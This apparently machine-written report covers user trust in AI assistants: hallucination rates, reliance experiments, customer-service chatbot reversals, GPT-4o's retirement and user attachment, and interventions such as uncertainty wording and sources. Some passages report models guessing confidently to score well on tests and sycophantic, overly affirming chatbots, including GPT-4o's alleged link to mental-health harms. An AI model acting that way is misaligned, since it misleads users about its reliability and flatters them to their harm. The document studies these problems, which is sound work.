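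In late October 2026, the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Guessing is a separate problem from lack of knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, and Gemini 4 Carbon answered more correctly than Argon but also guessed more.

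The rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't get right, so a rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. Carbon answered 58 questions in 100 correctly and gave a wrong answer to 11 percent of the other 42, or about five. The test's overall score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the same breakdown can be worked out for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 48.

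| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | about 79% |

The last column matters most to a user who has just received a definite answer. Someone who has used Argon and reasonably expects 96 percent of definite answers to be right would overestimate Opus by 17 points, even though Opus answers more questions correctly overall. Opus's 79 percent is also close to the reliability in the worked example, where a user who notices one in five errors ends up with a trust of 0.89.

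These are hard questions, and models would do better on most everyday ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, it removed questions that had become too easy, so the newer rates are not comparable with earlier ones. Rates also depend on how hallucination is defined. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2 percent and later 2 percent, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). The 50 percent for the same model comes from different questions and a different measure. An operator choosing an assistant would learn more by testing it on the questions its customers ask.

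Models guess partly because many tests reward guessing, as Artificial Analysis (2025) points out. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of getting a question right. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining to answer earns none. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing loses 0.4 points on average, so declining is better.

Users may reward guessing too, because they always notice when an assistant declines to answer. Suppose a user asks questions like those in the test, notices only one in five of the wrong answers, and counts a refusal or partial answer as a failure. If each failure weighs three times as much as a success, her trust would settle at 0.25 for Argon and 0.56 for Opus. She would trust Opus more partly because it knows more and partly because she would mistake most of its wrong guesses for correct answers.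 The gap would be smaller if she minded a refusal less than a wrong answer.

### Trust that carries over to other tasks

People use the same assistant for different tasks, and it may be much better at some than at others. When Artificial Analysis introduced its test, models from three companies led in the six subject areas, so the best model for a legal question was not necessarily the best for a medical one. Few users know these rankings, so most can judge an assistant only by how it answered their earlier questions.

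Suppose a user mostly has an assistant polish her emails. The assistant does this well 95 times in 100, and she notices every error because she can judge the result by reading it. With the same weights as before, her trust settles at 0.86. She then asks about a tax rule, and the assistant is right about tax only 60 percent of the time. If she trusts it as much as she does with emails, she overestimates its reliability by 26 percentage points.

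Asking more tax questions may not correct her trust much. If she notices only one tax error in five, her trust in the assistant on tax would settle at 0.79, even if she kept it separate from her experience with emails. She has the most reason to be careful with tasks whose results she can't judge, but she also learns the least about the assistant from them.

Distrust also carries over from one type of question to another, though only in part. In another experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and maths questions and made the system confidently wrong on only one type. Bets on that type fell by 0.94 cents. Bets on the other type fell by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, although the system was as good at those questions as before.

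A few visible errors in one area can make people reject an assistant's good advice in another. For example, an obvious mistake in a sum might discourage someone from asking about train times, which the assistant may get right nearly every time. Whether users trust the assistant too much or too little depends on whether their early tasks happened to show its strengths or its weaknesses.

### Users who trust assistants too little

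Some people avoid assistants or reject good advice from them. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot at most once. With no time limit, these people solved 51.5 percent of the puzzles. Those who used it more often solved 80.0 percent when it was right and 20.4 percent when it was wrong. Because it was wrong half the time, they averaged about 50 percent, so avoiding the chatbot did not lower overall scores.

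If the chatbot were right 90 percent of the time and people used it in the same way, they would solve about 74 percent of the puzzles, while those who avoided it would still solve 51.5 percent. By this estimate, using the chatbot helps if it is right more than about 52 percent of the time. This figure is rough, because the people who avoided the chatbot may have differed from the others in other ways. But the experiments used a far worse assistant than most people have, which makes overreliance look more harmful than it usually is and disuse look less harmful.

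Even people who opened the chatbot rejected some of its right answers. In the same experiment they rejected a fifth of them when they had unlimited time, and a third when they had 30 seconds per puzzle, though some of those may simply have run out of time. The extended Beta model ignores this. If *g* is the share of right answers that a user wrongly takes for errors, the share of answers she counts as failures becomes:

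n = (1 − r)d + rg

This can reverse the result of the worked example. The user who notices one error in five has a trust level of 0.89. If she also mistakes 7 percent of the assistant's right answers for errors, roughly the share that people rejected in the first puzzle experiment, her trust settles at about 0.76, below the assistant's reliability of 0.80. Right answers outnumber errors four to one, so wrongly doubting a small share of them can outweigh missing most of the errors. In this example, she overtrusts the assistant only if *g* is below about 5 percent.

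The puzzles probably make *g* look larger than it usually is, because the researchers chose ones whose right answers seem wrong. Few people would doubt a correct statement about a baggage limit. This means that a low detection rate alone doesn't show that people trust assistants too much. Researchers also need to measure how often users doubt right answers.

Experts should notice more errors in their own field. If a tax adviser notices four of every five errors, her trust in the assistant from the worked example settles at 0.64, while a client who notices one in five settles at 0.89. The adviser is further from the true figure of 0.80, but trusting it too little does little harm if she checks the answers anyway and uses the good ones, whereas the client acts on most of the bad ones.

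These experiments tested few experts. Most participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues lacked specialist knowledge. When they changed a model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39 percent of the same questions. The closest evidence about experts comes from the first puzzle experiment, in which people who did better on a short intelligence test were much less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, though being good at puzzles isn't the same as having professional training.

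Expertise may also fade if people stop using it. Shaw and Nave cite reports that doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI system during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it. If that happens more widely, experts could catch a smaller share of an assistant's errors the longer they work with it, and their trust would rise even if the assistant stayed the same.

A survey that asks people whether they trust assistants can't show which error is more common, because people may report little trust in an assistant and still use it a lot. People without special knowledge score about 35 percent on exam questions like those Steyvers and colleagues used, while the models tested in that study scored about 50 percent. Someone who expected such a model to be right half the time would hardly say she trusted it, but she would still do better by taking its answers than by relying on her own.

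## Attachment and withdrawal in conversational products

Two well-known companies that used AI for customer service changed their approach in 2025, mostly for reasons other than those shops and hotels gave for returning robots. A chatbot has no moving parts to break and takes up no lobby space, so a disappointed company can leave it running and change something else.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

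In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been too large a factor in organising the work and that the result was "lower quality". According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), he now wanted customers always to be able to speak to a human.

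Klarna kept using the assistant. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reports that its workload had grown to the equivalent of 800 full-time employees. Klarna began its return to human agents with a pilot of two remote workers, and Siemiatkowski hoped such recruits would eventually replace the few thousand human agents the company hired through outsourcing firms. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first".

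Siemiatkowski said that AI often handles basic tasks, such as checking a payment, more efficiently than people do, while customers with complex problems tend to be more satisfied with a skilled person. He gave no error rates or satisfaction scores, so the "lower quality" could mean that answers were wrong, that correct answers didn't settle the problem, or that customers wanted a person. He also admitted that Klarna's phone menus and help pages had not been the best, so some of the assistant's early success may have come from questions that a good web page would have answered.

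Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a new voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Staff disagreed. The Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones.

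The union took the bank to a workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts. A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. In its statement, the bank did not mention mistakes by the bot or any plan to remove it.

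Both sides could be right about the calls, because demand can grow by more than the 2,000 calls a week that the bot takes. But it is not obvious that 2,000 calls justified cutting 45 jobs. If all 45 employees worked 38 hours a week, they supplied 1,710 hours a week, or about 51 minutes for each call the bot took. If an average call lasted ten minutes, the bot saved about 333 hours a week, the work of about nine people. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but it did not publish them.

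### A reported success at LINEMO

SoftBank, which once promoted Pepper, now sells AI customer service. In July 2026 it became the exclusive Japanese partner of Sierra, an American company whose AI agents answer enquiries and handle tasks such as returns. SoftBank (2026) announced that Sierra's agent had raised the share of enquiries resolved at LINEMO, its online-only mobile brand, from 83 to 97 percent, and customer satisfaction from 74 to 93 percent. These measures are closer to what a customer wants than the number of passers-by who stopped, which SoftBank advertised for Pepper.

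SoftBank did not define "resolved" or give the number of customers or the period covered. It is also unclear what the agent replaced. SoftBank compared it with LINEMO's "existing customer support service", while Sierra's *Announcing our partnership with SoftBank Corp* compared it with a "previous solution". Either phrase could mean human staff, an older chatbot or both. SoftBank's *Rebuilding Systems for the AI Era* (2026), published a week later, attributed the same 97 and 93 percent to a pilot at a call centre. But LINEMO has no shops and supports customers mainly through online chat and the messaging app LINE, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *软银与Sierra在日本推出AI客服服务，客户满意度由74%提高至93%* (2026).

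The companies also left out how often the agent passed a customer to a person. If it handed over the 20 hardest of every 100 enquiries and resolved 78 of the other 80, it would have a 97.5 percent resolution rate on the enquiries it kept. It would still have resolved fewer of the 100 than the old service, which resolved 83.

Unnoticed errors could also inflate the result. If a company counts an enquiry as resolved unless the customer complains or comes back, it counts a wrong answer as a success whenever the customer believes it. If customers noticed one wrong answer in five, an agent that was right 85 percent of the time would score 97 percent. Satisfaction would rise too, since customers would be just as pleased with a wrong answer they believed as with a right one. If customers had noticed all of the old service's failures, the real improvement would be from 83 to 85 percent.

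This is an extreme case, and a large improvement is plausible. In a demonstration, the agent checked a customer's identity and contract, recommended a cheaper or more suitable plan and sent a link to complete the change, none of which Pepper's scripts could have done. A mistake in that kind of task may also appear on the customer's next bill. But both companies have an interest in the figures, because SoftBank sells the product and its Vision Fund 2 has invested in Sierra. Sierra also said that SoftBank planned to use the agent across its main mobile brands, whereas SoftBank said only that it planned to evaluate doing so.

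### OpenAI's two removals of GPT-4o

Customers rarely grow attached to a billing agent, but some people grew attached to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI launched in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users began protesting within hours, and within days OpenAI restored it as an option for paying users.

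OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. But in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch users from their chosen model to another in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic. People who valued the restored GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore lose it during the conversations they wanted it for.

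On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had more personality and better support for creative work, that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used.

The 0.1 percent is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say how many people it represented or whether the total included users who had no access to GPT-4o. For every 100 million users, it would be 100,000 people. If only one user in 20 could choose GPT-4o, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could. OpenAI's switching of emotional conversations may also have driven some users away before the count. Even so, nearly everyone had moved to other models, by choice or because the default had changed.

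Lawsuits may have contributed to GPT-4o's retirement. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, links the retirement to eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the lawsuits, so the link is an inference. However, Wu reports that OpenAI had already described GPT-5 as an improvement because it produced less unhealthy emotional reliance than GPT-4o. The attachment that made some users want to keep GPT-4o may therefore have been one of the company's reasons for retiring it.

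### What the protesters wanted to keep

More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, according to Entrepreneur. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August 2025. In about 27 percent of the posts, the writers expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in 13 percent they said they depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both, and most fit none of the study's categories.

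The way OpenAI made the change also seems to have mattered. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15 percent of the others. Grief and talk of friendship were no more common in those posts than in the rest. Part of the protest was therefore about losing a choice, which people can resent even when the product means little to them.

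Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts up to March 2026, and sorted them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited "trust and relational continuity", the largest category. That category also covers emotional support, a sense of safety and the loss of a relationship, so it doesn't measure how many people trusted the model's answers. The average account posted about ten times, and committed campaigners probably posted far more often than people who merely preferred the old model.

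*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users' attempts to recreate the model before OpenAI retired it. Eight months after the retirement, campaigners were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that others could run it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, quotes one campaigner as saying they wanted the finished dish and not the recipe.

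GPT-4o's personality can't be the whole explanation, because users made similar complaints about a much later change. In November 2026, fans of GPT-5.6 called its replacement inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). The replacement may also have differed less than users felt. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, tested the claim that the newer ones had become cold and found that their empathy had not changed.

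Regulation can also end a product that people are attached to. On 15 July 2026, the day new rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect, at least two Chinese platforms removed companion characters that users had created. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese report on the users, describes a restaurant owner who was telling her AI partner she was on her way home when a notice appeared saying that the character no longer existed. Some users copied years of conversations into other programs, but others thought a character rebuilt elsewhere would not be the same one.

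Physical robots can inspire similar attachment. Moxie, a companion robot for children, shut down when its maker ran out of money. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes videos of children crying and pleading to save it. Moxie and GPT-4o both disappeared while some users still wanted them, unlike the Peppers that companies returned after people lost interest.

### Whether the novelty wears off

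The campaign shows that some attachment lasted, but campaigners are not representative of users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used GPT-4o for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation.

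People spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day with the chatbot, and this hardly changed over the four weeks. But the researchers had told participants to chat for at least five minutes a day, and most did roughly that, though the text group averaged only 4.35 minutes. The steady use is therefore better evidence that participants followed instructions than that their interest outlasted the novelty.

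In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model on weekdays for four weeks and give their opinion after every conversation. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more.

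Novelty affected some things more than others. People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and the difference between the ratings did not change significantly over the month. People may keep using an assistant because it is useful even after its charm fades, much as returning customers at the robot café stopped chatting but kept ordering coffee.

Meanwhile, participants grew more attached to the model. Each week they rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, and these ratings rose by about 2 points a week on average, faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. About 23 percent of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, an estimated one more person showed this pattern.

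Neither trial shows how long people would continue by choice. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and tried to reach them again about a year later. Of the 439 who answered, 331 (75 percent) still used chatbots. If everyone who did not answer had stopped, the share still using them would be 28 percent. The survey included only active users, so it missed anyone who had tried the service once and lost interest.

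### Attachment and belief in the answers

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. But Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end of the trial, and they describe the finding as exploratory. Trust may lead to dependence, dependence may lead people to report more trust, or good conversations may produce both. Heavier users were also lonelier and more dependent, but people chose how long to talk, so the direction is again unclear.

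Kirk and colleagues assigned warmth and topics at random, so their results are better evidence about causes. The table gives average differences over the month, in points out of 100. "Reliance" combines acting on the model's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions.

| Rating | Warm versions compared with cold | Personal topics compared with political |
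|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |

Warmth made people feel much better understood and slightly raised their reliance on the model, but it didn't make them think the model more helpful. The topic affected reliance more than warmth did. People who talked about personal matters relied on the model more than those who debated politics, yet found it less helpful. Part of the difference in reliance is probably due to how it was measured, since a conversation about a quarrel with a sister produces more advice to act on than one about housing policy. A helpfulness rating is also only a rough guide to trust in the model's answers, because it doesn't show whether people would catch a wrong one.

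Direct studies of trust have produced conflicting results. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people had slightly less confidence in a chatbot's competence (cognitive trust) when it behaved like a companion. The chatbot's claims about its relationship with the user consistently lowered this trust. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that people who used AI companions came to treat the companions' judgement and advice as reliable. One participant who had received useful advice intended to go back for more.

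These results may both be right, because the people in *CompanionSim* were judging simulated chatbots. Affection from a new chatbot can seem like a sales technique, whereas a long-standing user has had time to get some good advice from it. The user's attachment and trust could then grow together without either causing the other. *Generative Confidants* (2026) recommends separating attachment from emotional trust because one can be mistaken for the other. A pupil in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a study of Chinese middle schools, drew this distinction, attributing their trust to knowing that something would respond when they needed help, rather than to companionship or emotional value.

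Some of the GPT-4o protesters also distinguished attachment to a model from trust in its answers. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote in a post that Lai quotes. That person could have trusted GPT-5's answers more and still wanted GPT-4o back.

Attachment can therefore keep people using a machine whose answers they don't particularly trust. The earlier comparison between a robot and its alternatives needs another term to allow for this:

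advantage of using the assistant = trust in it − expected success elsewhere + value of its company

Suppose a user's trust in her assistant is 0.57 and she rates asking a well-informed friend at 0.70. Based on the answers alone, she should ask the friend. But if she values the assistant's companionship at 0.20 on the same scale, the assistant's total is 0.77, which is 0.07 more than the friend's, so she asks the assistant. She can therefore choose the less reliable adviser even if her trust is perfectly calibrated.

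Attachment can also keep a user from leaving after a failure that would have driven away a customer served by a robot. Staying gives her trust a chance to recover, but it also exposes her to later mistakes she may not notice.

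## Methods that help users trust the right amount

Users who keep consulting an assistant after it has failed, whether from attachment or habit, need a way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Making them more suspicious of all its answers is not enough, because they will then also reject answers that would have helped them.

### The two-by-two test

An output is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

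| | User accepts it | User rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Good reliance | Disuse |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Justified rejection |

A method helps users trust the right amount if it widens the gap between the share of right outputs they accept and the share of wrong outputs they accept. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user who rejects an answer finds the correct one herself half the time. The table uses invented figures to compare two kinds of warning.

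| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct results in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 78 |
| Warning on every answer | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 72 |
| Warning mainly on doubtful answers | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 82 |

The warning on every answer prevents four cases of overreliance but causes 16 of disuse. It would look like a success in a study that reported only the fall in overreliance, from 80 to 60 percent. The warning could still be worth having if accepting a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true of drug doses. But the gap between how often the user accepts right and wrong answers stays at 10 points, so the user is no better at judging the assistant.

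*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a test of this kind with 400 people. Participants answered hard logic questions from the American law school entrance exam, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right or wrong at random, and answered again. The table shows how often they switched to the advice when it differed from their first answer.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
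|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Argument only, without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three methods reduced overreliance, but only the reminder made people better at telling right advice from wrong by a statistically significant amount. Highlighting worked more like the warning on every answer, although its effect on right advice could be due to chance. No method produced a significant improvement in a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar, so a method that works for one task may fail for another. In the second task, highlighting made people less likely to adopt a good estimate in full (30 percent did, compared with 47 percent for plain advice).

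### Stating abilities and limits

Before users start, operators can tell them what a machine can and can't do. A warning that the machine may make mistakes gives users little help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because it applies equally to both. The robot in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment gave every player such a warning, but most still changed their answers when it disagreed with them.

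A more specific statement could work better. The invented store robot correctly answers 95 in 100 questions about opening hours, but only 15 in 100 about returning goods. If customers know this, ask about both topics equally often, and accept only the answers about opening hours, they will accept 86 percent of the robot's right answers and 6 percent of its wrong ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends simple summaries of expected performance, because a benchmark score of 85 percent means little to most people.

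Lessons about AI have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru found in 2025 that a short lesson did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. However, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

Warnings can also change what people think of a machine without changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI, not human, had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but did not reliably make them less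 sure that they were in the right or more willing to make up with the other person.

The chatbot took the user's side in every conversation, so the experiment can't show whether a banner would also discourage people from taking good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the banners did not change that feeling.

### Warnings that people stop reading

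*The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, suggests that people may stop noticing them because the same words appear under so many answers. Bo and colleagues raise the same concern about their own reminder, which each participant saw only four times.

One remedy is to attach warnings to particular answers. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. A browser extension sent each answer to a second language model, which checked it for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. The extension hid the results in the first week and displayed them in the second.

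Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the extension had made them more aware of possible harms. But they asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 10.8 percent of the visible warnings and 8.7 percent of the hidden ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extension flagged 44 percent of answers in the second week, mostly for minor problems, so users had good reason to ignore many of the warnings. The researchers also paid participants up to $40 to rate the warnings, and ordinary users would probably read fewer of them.

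When the extension reported that it had found no issues, some participants took this as confirmation that the answer was accurate. One wrote that it "makes me trust the information more". Users may therefore trust the errors a checker misses more than they would have without the checker. Elangovan and colleagues did not record which answers were right, so they can't tell how often this happened.

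### Less humanlike form and wording

Crolic and colleagues found that a plainer design lowers people's expectations of a chatbot before they use it. But it seems to have little effect on whether they follow the chatbot's advice. In Holbrook and colleagues' online experiment, players deferred to a humanoid about as often as to a machine that answered by text.

Neutral wording may make an assistant more persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether an invented city should set money aside for the risks of a flood barrier, as experts had advised. An assistant then argued against the experts, always with the same arguments but in wording that was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. For some people, it also explained the arguments with examples from their own work or hobbies. The neutral version without personal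 examples lowered people's confidence in the experts most.

In all four versions, most people who had first approved the budget later rejected it, and the wording made no detectable difference. The two-by-two test doesn't apply because the researchers designed the scenario so that neither side was right. Still, operators can't assume that a drier assistant is safer. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more.

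### Expressing uncertainty

The way an assistant words its confidence can greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's".

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of such wording. In the study, 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, and most of these people saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some participants, the engine expressed doubt about half of its answers, chosen regardless of whether they were right.

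| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 52.2% |

The first-person wording passes the test, although this breakdown was exploratory. Doubts expressed at random may have helped because participants more often said they had searched the internet themselves when the system expressed doubt (34 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent), and a search can confirm a right answer as well as expose a wrong one. The wording also made people less keen to use the system. On the questions the system got wrong, they still did worse than people who had no AI, who answered 65 percent correctly.

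More detailed displays of uncertainty have not done better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each reasoning step, and others saw the uncertain words highlighted in red. Highlighting increased trust in general, when a warning should reduce it. Acceptance rose from 83 to 89 percent for right answers and from 52 to 57 percent for wrong ones.

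The scores for each step hardly changed which answers people accepted, but they discouraged checking. Participants opened a link for 32 percent of the questions, compared with 56 percent when they saw no scores. None of the displays improved accuracy, perhaps because language models often give wrong answers high confidence scores. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that with long answers, users also have to decide which uncertain parts matter enough to check.

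### Explanations and sources

Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult trivia questions with prewritten answers from a fictional assistant. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
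|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers seemed plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, so they pass the test.

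However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and some said that an answer was more credible simply because it had sources. The sources in the experiment were real and relevant, but an assistant could gain the same credibility by citing pages that don't support its answer.

Explanations helped people reject wrong answers when they contained a visible contradiction. One wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70 percent of wrong answers with contradictions like this and 83 percent of those with consistent explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A shop assistant program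 could make checking easy by linking to the exact line of the returns policy.

### Answering first

Some systems ask users to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting advice. According to *AI Watchdog*, such methods reduce overreliance more reliably than explanations do for single decisions. But in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three of these methods failed, particularly among participants who were less inclined to think hard.

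Having users answer before they see a machine's advice does not guarantee that they will trust it the right amount. Players in Holbrook's experiment answered before the robot did, but still changed more than half of their answers when it disagreed. Bo and colleagues' participants also answered first, and still followed more than half of the wrong advice when it came in plain form. Neither experiment included people who saw the advice immediately, so overreliance might have been even worse without the first answer.

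People may also dislike the extra work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. The method also makes no sense for many customer questions, since someone who asks where the shoes are has no answer of their own to give. It suits decisions that customers can form their own view about, such as which of two phone plans is better for them.

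### Letting users correct the machine

Customers can report errors they notice if the machine gives them an easy way to do it. In the mock-restaurant trial described in Terashima, Yano and colleagues' *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026), a feedback button helped raise the share of correct orders from 55 to 86 percent.

The button results fit the two-by-two test well. Without help, the robot would have got 15 of the 50 orders in the second round wrong. Customers used the button to correct eight of these (53 percent), and apparently rejected none of the orders that the robot got right. Because there were only 15 errors, the true share that customers would catch could be anywhere from about 27 to 79 percent.

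In the round without a button, participants rated their wish to give further instructions or point out mistakes at 4.5 out of 5. But some customers in the second round did not press the button even when the robot failed, especially primary school children, who found it harder to predict what the robot would do next. Because participants were watching the robot closely at an event, Terashima and colleagues expect diners in a real restaurant to catch fewer mistakes, and suggest that the robot should display what it is doing.

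A button helps when people can see the error, such as the wrong drink, but not when a customer believes a wrong answer about the deadline for returns. Users of assistants can already type a correction, but they have to know that something is wrong. Even when the *Safety Nudges* extension showed a warning, users challenged or corrected the chatbot only 6.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent when the warnings were hidden.

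### Handing over to a person

A machine can pass a request to a person when the customer asks for one or when the machine's confidence in its answer is low. Klarna's chief executive wants customers always to be able to ask for a person, but this helps only those who realise they need one. Passing on low-confidence requests can also protect customers who would have believed a wrong answer, provided low confidence is a reasonable guide to when the machine is wrong.

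An assistant can be right more often if it hands over the questions it is least sure of. For example, if it would get 80 of 100 questions right and hands over the 20 it is least sure of, ten of which it would have got wrong, it gets 70 of the remaining 80 right, or 87.5 percent. Handing over 20 at random would leave it at 80 percent on average. Choosing by confidence seems feasible, because Steyvers and colleagues found that language models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did.

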